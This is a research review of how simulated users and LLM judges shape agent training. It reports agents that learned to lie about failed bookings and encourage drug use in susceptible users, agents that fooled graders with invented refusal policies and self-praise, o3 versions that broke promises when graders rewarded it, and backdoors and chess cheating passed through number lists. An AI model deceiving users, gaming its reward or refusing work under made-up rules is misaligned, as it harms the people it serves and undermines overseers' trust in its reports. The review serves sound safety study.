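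### Why models slip back into the assistant's manner

Developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, and telling a model to play a customer seems to override this training only partly. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

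They took 720 conversations between people and chatbots and had the model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Both reflections covered the same topic, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removed most of what the topic contributed and left what the role contributed. The average difference at a given layer is the *user role vector*:

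v = mean over conversations of (h_user − h_assistant).

To test whether this direction affects behavior, they added it to the model's activations while the model wrote:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation, and α sets the strength of the push. They asked the model to write requests to an assistant, without telling it to act like a person. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The average was 1.5 without the push, 3.8 with a push of α = 0.3 at the 11th layer, and 1.05 with an equal push in the opposite direction. For a furniture assembly task, the push towards the user produced a brief request for help, while the opposite push produced a paragraph of instructions about laying out the parts and tightening the fasteners.

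The user direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant traits the researchers tested. It opposed being accommodating, rational and cooperative most strongly, although none of the relationships was very strong. This fits the behavior in the τ-bench studies. If the model represents playing a user as partly the opposite of being cooperative, it will become more cooperative as well as more polite when it falls back on its usual role.

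Jeong and colleagues also measured the strength of the user role while the model simulated users in conversations of 20 to 40 messages, and it declined under all four prompts they tried. A simulated customer may therefore start in character and become more accommodating later, when a real customer might be losing patience with the agent's mistakes. Prompts with detailed instructions about writing style produced a weaker user role on average than prompts that gave only the goal. This may help explain why the persona prompt for GPT-5-mini worked so poorly, though the two studies used different models.

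Pushing the model harder towards the user role doesn't solve the problem. In math tutoring, real students made a mistake in 10% of their messages and expressed doubt in 34%, compared with 25% and 57% for simulated students at α = 0.3. The push also made the simulated students less distinct from one another, even though the prompt described their individual habits. The analysis relies mainly on one fairly small model and on language models as judges. It shows that the assistant's manner corresponds to something measurable inside the model, but not which stage of training produces it.

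### Agents that learned to manipulate users

A simulated user's habits become more dangerous when the user also provides the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, a simulator rated its replies, and the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. The next round used the updated model.

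In one setting, users asked the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The agent started as a safety-trained model that almost always behaved well in this setting, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

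In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and asked the chatbot for support. At first, all the users rewarded encouragement. The researchers then divided them into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and an independent group, who preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

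An agent that can recognize the 2% of users who are susceptible can learn to treat them differently from the other 98%, because the best policy can differ for each situation the agent can recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement gets a reward of 1 from susceptible users and 0 from the rest, while honest advice gets the reverse. An agent that couldn't tell the users apart would average 0.02 for encouragement and 0.98 for honesty, so it would learn to be honest with everyone. An agent that can tell them apart can get 1 every time by encouraging the susceptible users and being honest with the rest. This raises its average reward only from 0.98 to 1, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. A developer who read a random sample of 50 conversations would find, on average, only one with a susceptible user.

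Williams and colleagues made susceptible users easy to distinguish from the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, with instructions to imply that a susceptible user was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Vulnerability in real users may be harder to detect. The experiment shows that an agent can learn in training to identify the few users who reward bad behavior and to behave badly only with them. It doesn't show that an ordinary simulated user would encourage manipulation by accident, because the researchers chose which behavior the users would reward.

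Two safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's results on safety tests but reduced its harmful behavior in these settings only slightly. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original one.

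More recent work describes a milder form of the same problem in ordinary training. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's errors, so an agent can earn their approval without completing the task. An obvious response is to stop using the simulated user's approval as the reward.

### LOGIGEN and a reward taken from the database

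*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates customer-service tasks, each with a working database behind it. A language model plays the customer, but ordinary code alone scores each attempt, by comparing the database with a target state that contains the correct changes. An attempt succeeds only if the two match, apart from technical details such as timestamps.

The code can also reward partial progress. If D_t is the number of differences between the database and the target after step t, and D_0 is the number at the start, progress is

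P_t = 1 − min(D_t, D_0)/D_0,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The agent earns P_t − P_{t−1} for each successful step and a penalty for each action that violates a store rule. A flattering message changes nothing in the database and so earns nothing directly.

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the agent could still become too dependent on one simulated customer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on example conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in two versions of the experiment. The researchers set its temperature to 0.1 in one, so that it nearly always chose the most likely words, and to 1.0 in the other, which made its replies more varied. As training proceeded, they tested each agent on τ²-Bench, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1.

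The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward in training, and sooner. Its τ²-Bench scores stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, its retail score peaked at about step 600–700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

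The test with DeepSeek-V3.2 matters because τ²-Bench's tasks and tools also differ from those in the training environment. If those differences had caused the decline, the agent should have got worse with both customers, but it got worse only with the unfamiliar one.

The database check did not prevent this overfitting. It makes the reward accurate for each conversation, but the simulated customer still influences which conversations take place. If a particular phrase gets DeepSeek-V3.2 to reveal a useful detail, an agent that uses it will issue more correct refunds and receive more reward. The same phrase may not get that detail from GPT-4.1 or a person.

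Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned wordings that drew extra hints or more favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit an agent that had only adapted to how DeepSeek-V3.2 gives information. The higher training reward does not prove exploitation on its own either, since a more predictable customer probably makes fewer mistakes that spoil a good attempt. The decline with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence because it shows that the later agent did worse with a new customer, whatever the mechanism.

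The pattern resembles the result of the Doom experiment, in which the controller trained in the most predictable world model scored highest in simulation and lowest in the real game. In both cases, more randomness in the simulator made training harder and the trained agent more robust. But a higher temperature only varies one model's responses and doesn't remove tendencies that appear in DeepSeek-V3.2's output at every temperature. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several different models as customers in future work.

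The experiment also affects how to interpret LOGIGEN's main result, because DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and testing. The finished 32-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the original Qwen3-32B. The developers used the safer temperature of 1.0 in training, but the 79.5% still measures performance with the same simulated customer the agent trained with.

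Even with a realistic customer, a database check misses some of what people care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's check had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. They rated the agent's efficiency and manner nearly the same in both groups. People can be wrong about what the agent did to the database, and some τ-bench tasks are faulty, so the check isn't necessarily wrong in every disagreement. But it can give a correct refusal the same reward as a completed refund, and an infuriating conversation the same reward as a pleasant one.

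### Testing the trained assistants with people

LOGIGEN's experiment used GPT-4.1 to simulate customers, so it doesn't show how either agent would do with real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested their trained assistants with 283 people (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026), but those assistants held ordinary conversations and did not use tools.

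The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three relied on prompts: one told the model to play a user, one began with a real person's opening message, and one added a randomly chosen personality. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on messages people had written to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the reward.

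In the test with people, each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose the better one. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, with different language models as judges. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original.

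| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple prompt | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompt and a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Prompt with a personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no clear preference between the original assistant and the one trained with the simple-prompt simulator, whose win rate had a 95% confidence interval of 46.5–54.9%. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both, and it beat the simple-prompt version 57.3% of the time. Training with an unrealistic simulated user therefore had no measurable benefit or harm for people here.

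In simulation, the simple-prompt assistant's score had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own training user. When Suh and colleagues replaced that user with the fine-tuned simulator, the improvement shrank to 12 points, from 60.9 to 72.9. Testing with a different simulator revealed part of the problem, but the assistant still appeared to make progress that people didn't notice. One possible reason is that the same two judges provided both the training reward and these scores, so changing the user would not have removed any bias in the judges. Another is that the people worked only on writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered a wider range.

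Prompting a stronger model to play the user didn't help much either. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter simulator with the newer Qwen3-32B, still using personality prompts, changed the win rate on WildBench from 61.3% to 63.3%, which was not a significant improvement. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns more from fine-tuning on human messages, whereas a more capable prompted model writes more fluently but no more like a person.

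The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of WildBench's creative writing criteria than the simple-prompt version, but the two did not differ significantly in math or coding. Customer service probably falls in between, because a refund has a correct outcome but the agent may need a long conversation to reach it. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with it outperformed one trained with prompts and real opening messages by a margin that grew with each turn, so a poor simulator's errors may matter more in longer conversations.

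Suh and colleagues leave tasks like those in τ-bench to future work. Phan and colleagues trained agents in eight interactive environments. Agents trained with a simulator based on human conversations outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine unfamiliar simulators, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to writing. But all nine simulators were language models, and Suh and colleagues' simple-prompt assistant also improved with every simulator they tried, without becoming more appealing to people.

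## Simulated referees and agents that learn to please them

Biased referees may partly explain why Suh and colleagues' assistant improved in simulation but not for people. A referee's scores determine which attempts training reinforces, so its biases can shape an agent even when the simulated user is realistic.

### How a referee's score becomes an update

A referee can score a rollout against a list of criteria, or rubric, as Plesner and colleagues' referees did. It can also give the whole rollout one mark, which is called direct scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used direct scoring with marks from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the referee gave each one, so a referee that gave 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 would produce a reward of 7.4.

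They also tried pairwise comparison, in which the referee picks the better of two attempts and each attempt's reward is its share of wins against the rest of its group. A group of eight attempts has 28 pairs to compare, and training took about six times as long as with direct scoring.

A reward can also come directly from a model's probabilities. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked a referee whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depends on how likely the referee would be to write the same text as the agent. This reward can pass on traits that the text doesn't visibly show.

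GRPO then compares the scores within a group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the lamp refund score 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2. The mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 1, 5, 5 and 9 would produce the same advantages. If the last attempt in the first group scored 0.1 above the mean only because it ended with a warmer sentence, GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as the attempt that scored 9 in the second group. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With that version, the largest advantage would be 0.1 in the first group and 4 in the second.

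### Length, wording and self-praise

Agents readily learn the form of answer that a referee rewards. Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", then tested them on new questions. A grader that rewarded long answers made the answers to these questions longer in all eight runs. With OLMo-2-13B as the referee, Llama-3.1-8B began answering one set of questions in full sentences and its answers doubled in length, but a third of the answers it used to get wrong became correct.

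In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one bias at a time to the referee. Qwen3.5-27B scored each reply against a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply contained a chosen feature. The feature was either specific words, a specific format, a phrase of blessing (which they class as tone) or praise of the reply itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical tasks, for eight combinations of bias and task.

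In six of the eight, the agent learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature had coincided with good replies early in training, because GRPO then reinforced both together. The table shows benchmark scores after training.

| Referee used in training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
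| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for a blessing | Not exploited | 43.2 |

Of these features, self-praise is the most similar to a confident tone, and it did the most damage. But a fixed bonus of 0.5 is easier to learn from than the smaller, overlapping biases of an ordinary referee, so these runs don't show how often such biases cause problems in practice.

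This kind of exploitation can happen without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer working with a referee that gave extra weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those words.

### Invented rules that impress several referees

In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents learned elaborate ways to exploit referees that nobody had deliberately biased. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them as referees for smaller agents. They then also scored the agents with gpt-oss-120b itself, as a stand-in for a fair grader.

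When referees gave a score without reasoning first, agents eventually earned nearly full marks from them, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave these agents fell. Larger referees only delayed this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) similarly found that agents exploited larger referees less deeply than smaller ones from the same model family.

A Llama-3.1-8B agent learned to deceive both gpt-oss-120b and a referee that reasoned before scoring. Such referees had seemed to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b's scores rose along with theirs, but the researchers discovered the deception when they read 100 of the agent's outputs. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, for example, the agent refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing text. It then added a false end-of-response marker and a note that the refusal was correct.

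This strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with another model's. The agent scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

Testing the referees on a fixed set of replies would not have revealed the difference between them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter referee without reasoning scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning referee used to train the Llama agent scored 85.9. The agents trained with reasoning referees also improved slowly for the first 700–1,000 steps, and then their scores rose sharply, so a shorter experiment might have missed the exploit.

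### Preference for a model's own answers

Language models also tend to favor their own output when they act as referees. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this with coding and instruction-following tasks that software can check. It divides the rate at which a model wrongly passes its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

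On the coding tasks, ten of the twelve models had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, while gpt-oss-120b's was 6 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so its high ratio is probably due largely to how rarely it passed other models' failures. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Some apparent self-preference may not be favoritism. A model that can't solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer to it, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked for this by comparing a referee's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models often preferred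 their own answers because those answers were better, but that harmful self-preference persisted on tasks the referee did badly. The cause matters less for training, because an agent that shares its referee's weaknesses gets rewarded either way for mistakes the referee can't detect.

There is less evidence that training makes an agent write more like its referee. Pombal and colleagues measured verdicts without training an agent on them. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises the concern that a Qwen referee could teach a Qwen agent its family's phrasing and sentence lengths instead of better caregiving. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two model families through post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The models' stories became more predictable, but when the models judged stories, their preference for predictable ones barely changed. That counts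 against the idea that a model's writing and judging change together, though the study didn't test what an agent learns from such a judge.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the referee's acceptance rate wasn't inflated.

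Llama-3.1-8B went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to accepting 57%, and Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%, so the agent wasn't just learning a style specific to Qwen. It wasn't exploiting length either, since the wrong answers that passed became shorter on average.

Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the agent from writing out its reasoning. The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate agent has less room to exploit its referee. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points.

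Changing the procedure also helped. When the referee had to commit to its own answer before using the agent's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute. This works for math, but many customer-service conversations have no single answer to commit to.

### Empty answers and how an agent finds them

Some referees accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed into replies such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The referee, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding these replies even though it was supposed to compare them with a correct answer.

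Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, investigated why agents exploit some of these flaws and not others. The agent first has to produce an empty answer by chance, and the referee then has to accept it. They multiply the two rates by the number of attempts in a training step to get the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N · p · FPR.

Here N is the number of attempts (256), p is how often the agent produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the referee accepts it. One referee accepted a lone "{" on 63% of math problems, even though it scored 97.9% on an accuracy test. If the agent wrote "{" in 1.2% of attempts, the exposure would be about 1.9 rewards per step, roughly the lowest level at which any pattern took hold in the main runs.

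Their untrained agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote empty answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns they studied, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on examples that included the patterns. The agent then exploited a pattern in 12 of 33 runs. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the referee accepted most often in only six runs. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, although the collapse with Qwen2.5-72B shows that exploitation can happen without planting.

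All 12 cases involved problems that the untrained agent solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives an accepted attempt a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group are accepted. If the referee accepts one attempt in a group of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets only 0.54. An accepted answer of just "{" therefore has a much larger effect on the agent when every genuine attempt in the group fails than when most of them pass.

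### Correct answers that a referee rejects

A referee that is too strict about one kind of task can make an agent stop attempting it. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict referee rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama then declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known in a separate test, but still answered questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the capitals it had declined to name right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

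To confirm the cause, they set a grader's verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left the other 738 training questions alone. Llama refused 5% of the test questions about capitals after training with all 12 answers accepted, and 90% after training with all 12 rejected. Its overall refusal rate stayed at 6–8%, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the problem.

Errors about individual answers spread much less. On training questions, referees rewarded their own agent's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other referees did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The agent had mostly memorized the wrong answers to the training questions. By the same logic, a shop referee that occasionally passes a bad refund might do little lasting harm, while one that consistently fails the agent for granting valid claims for damaged goods might teach it to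 refuse all such claims. However, Yue and Vance's evidence comes from short factual questions, and their one test on a refusal task was inconclusive.

### When one model plays environment and referee

In Simia (Li and colleagues) and DreamGym, the same model simulates the environment and judges whether the agent succeeded. It can therefore generate a false success and then reward it. For example, if it reports that a refund went through for an order that doesn't exist, the transcript it later grades will show a successful refund, and it may give the agent a reward of 1.

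Using a different model as the referee wouldn't necessarily help, because even a perfectly fair referee that reads only the transcript has no evidence that the refund failed. Using the same model to simulate the environment and score the agent adds to the risk, because a result plausible enough for the model to invent will probably also seem plausible when it assigns the score. Checking a real database, as in LOGIGEN, would catch the error because the database contains no refund.

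Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator reports a false success for 10% of failed refunds. The referee passes 90% of these, but only 5% of the failed refunds that the simulator reports correctly. Then 13.5% of failed refunds earn a reward, compared with 5% if the simulator reported every failure correctly. If certain phrasings make a false success more likely, GRPO will reinforce them and the false-success rate will rise above 10%.

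Yang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with agents that write machine-learning programs. Running each program takes time on expensive hardware, so a copy of the agent's original model read the code, predicted the result and supplied the score. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile on competitions the agents hadn't trained on.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
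| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Predicted results | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Real results | 15.2 | 18.8 |

Training on predictions produced most of the improvement with less than a third of the computation. Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far an agent trained this way can fall short of the best possible score. One term in the limit depends on the largest bias in the predicted scores and doesn't shrink with more training or smaller steps. The limit therefore allows for a permanent loss but doesn't prove that one must occur.

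The experiment doesn't separate invented successes from other prediction errors, so it can't show how much of the shortfall the invented successes caused. Agents trained in Simia and DreamGym also improved in the original software, so combining the two roles doesn't always ruin training. But the reward inside such a system can't show that the agent has improved, because the model that counts the successes may also have invented them.

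### Beliefs about the grader in successive versions of o3

An agent can learn to exploit a referee by trial and error without representing the referee. A more capable model might work out what the scoring process rewards and aim for that, which is called *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe tests for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

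Simply telling a model what its grader prefers might not work, because the model could suspect a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's code grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy of the same version learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

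gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where each rate is how often the model writes comprehensions. A positive gap means it sides with the grader. Giving the two sides opposite preferences was necessary because, in early tests with a single preference, models assumed that other people shared it.

The researchers repeated this with two other coding habits, and with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in place of the users. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

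They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
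| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. So a test in which the model expected a reward for honesty would have been misleading.

These results are only indirect evidence about simulated referees. The documents described an automatic code grader, not a language model that judges conversations, and the researchers didn't compare training runs with different kinds of grader. The study therefore can't show whether a biased referee makes reward-seeking worse, or whether replacing the referee with executable checks would prevent it. Lyu and colleagues assume in their exposure score that an agent must first produce an exploit by chance, but these results suggest that this may not always be necessary. A model that can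 infer what its referee rewards might try an exploit it has never produced before.

### Whether learned reward hacking spreads

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This choice is unrelated to cheating, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

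Following a grader's taste in code is a mild side effect, but Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can also increase misaligned behavior on unfamiliar prompts. One response is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it no longer means disobeying instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere.

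They also caution that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model might learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without considering how its reward works. Yue and Vance's results support this distinction, since rewarding individual wrong answers hardly affected answers to new questions. Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots also often showed little wider change on standard tests, although the tests may have missed subtler effects.

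Agents that exploit their referees would be harder to detect if they concealed it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so, but they trained it to do this so that other researchers could practice finding hidden objectives. The experiments with ordinary referees mostly measured the exploit and performance on the task, so they do not show whether an agent that learns to flatter its referee also becomes more willing to lie or sabotage its work.

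## Hidden preferences that pass without visible signs

Most of the biases described so far leave signs a careful reader could find, such as longer answers, self-praise or an invented platform policy. A language model can also pass a preference to another model through text or scores that show no sign of it. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. It matters for simulators because a developer can't filter out a trait that appears nowhere in the data.

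### Owls and number lists

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed one copy of a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. When they fine-tuned another copy, the *student*, on the remaining lists, it came to prefer owls too, although it had never seen the instruction. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning.

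The teacher and student normally have to share a base model, so that both start from the same weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The numbers therefore seem to carry something specific to the model that wrote them, rather than a general association with owls that any model could learn.

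Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this condition. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

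Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap between the student's step and Δ can't be negative, whatever the input is. If Δ came from a small training step that made the teacher prefer owls, learning to copy the teacher's numbers also pushes the student towards owls or leaves its preference unchanged. A student with different starting weights would have different derivatives, so its step could point away from Δ.

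This guarantee is weak because it covers only one small step and the overlap may be close to zero. It also doesn't apply directly to the owl experiment, because the teacher there had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

### How an instruction becomes something a student can learn

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover instructions. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the model is doing. Adding that direction to the activations without the instruction has much the same effect. Such a direction is a *steering vector*, like the one Jeong and colleagues used to make Qwen write more like a user. For a prompt x, the teacher's vector is

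v_teacher = mean over x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

where h is the original model's activation. The student's vector, v_student, is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the activations under a neutral instruction. The two vectors became closely aligned as students trained on the teacher's numbers. When students trained on ordinary numbers, the alignment stayed at about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

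Blank and colleagues then removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists. These lists transferred almost nothing, even though the instruction was still there. When the researchers reset a trained student's activations along v_student to their original values, more than half of the trait's effect disappeared. A single direction therefore explains much, but not all, of the transfer.

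This account may explain why training on numbers can pass on a preference. The steering vector makes the teacher more likely to name cats, and it also changes which numbers the teacher picks, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns the vector to predict the numbers also acquires the preference for cats. In another model, the same preference corresponds to a different change in the numbers. Steering the model OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same instructions.

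The effect of an animal's vector on Qwen's stated favorite helps predict how well a preference for that animal will transfer (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals). The vectors for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, had no effect on the stated favorite, and none of those preferences transferred.

The effect is fragile, however. In three models, it appeared when Blank and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA, but not when they updated all the weights. It also didn't appear with plain gradient descent, the method in the derivation above, and needed an optimizer such as Adam that rescales the step for each weight. Another group got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Adam and similar optimizers are standard, so the choice of optimizer offers little protection in practice.

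A developer who tests a student for the teacher's exact preference may also miss what it learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favorite from lists of 30 colors, cities or animals and measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose in the student. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer rose more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of "green" more than "emerald". Each student started from the same model as its teacher, so these results don't show whether related traits pass between different models.

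### Skills, backdoors and cheating at chess

A favorite animal is harmless and easy to produce with an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits can pass too.

| Trait | Data the student read | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
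| Answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with men's names |
| Cheating at chess | 100,000 number lists | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The student learned the behavior and its trigger from number lists that contained no French and no names. In the chess task, an agent plays an opponent it can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board. Students of ordinary teachers, or of teachers with random steering vectors, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself.

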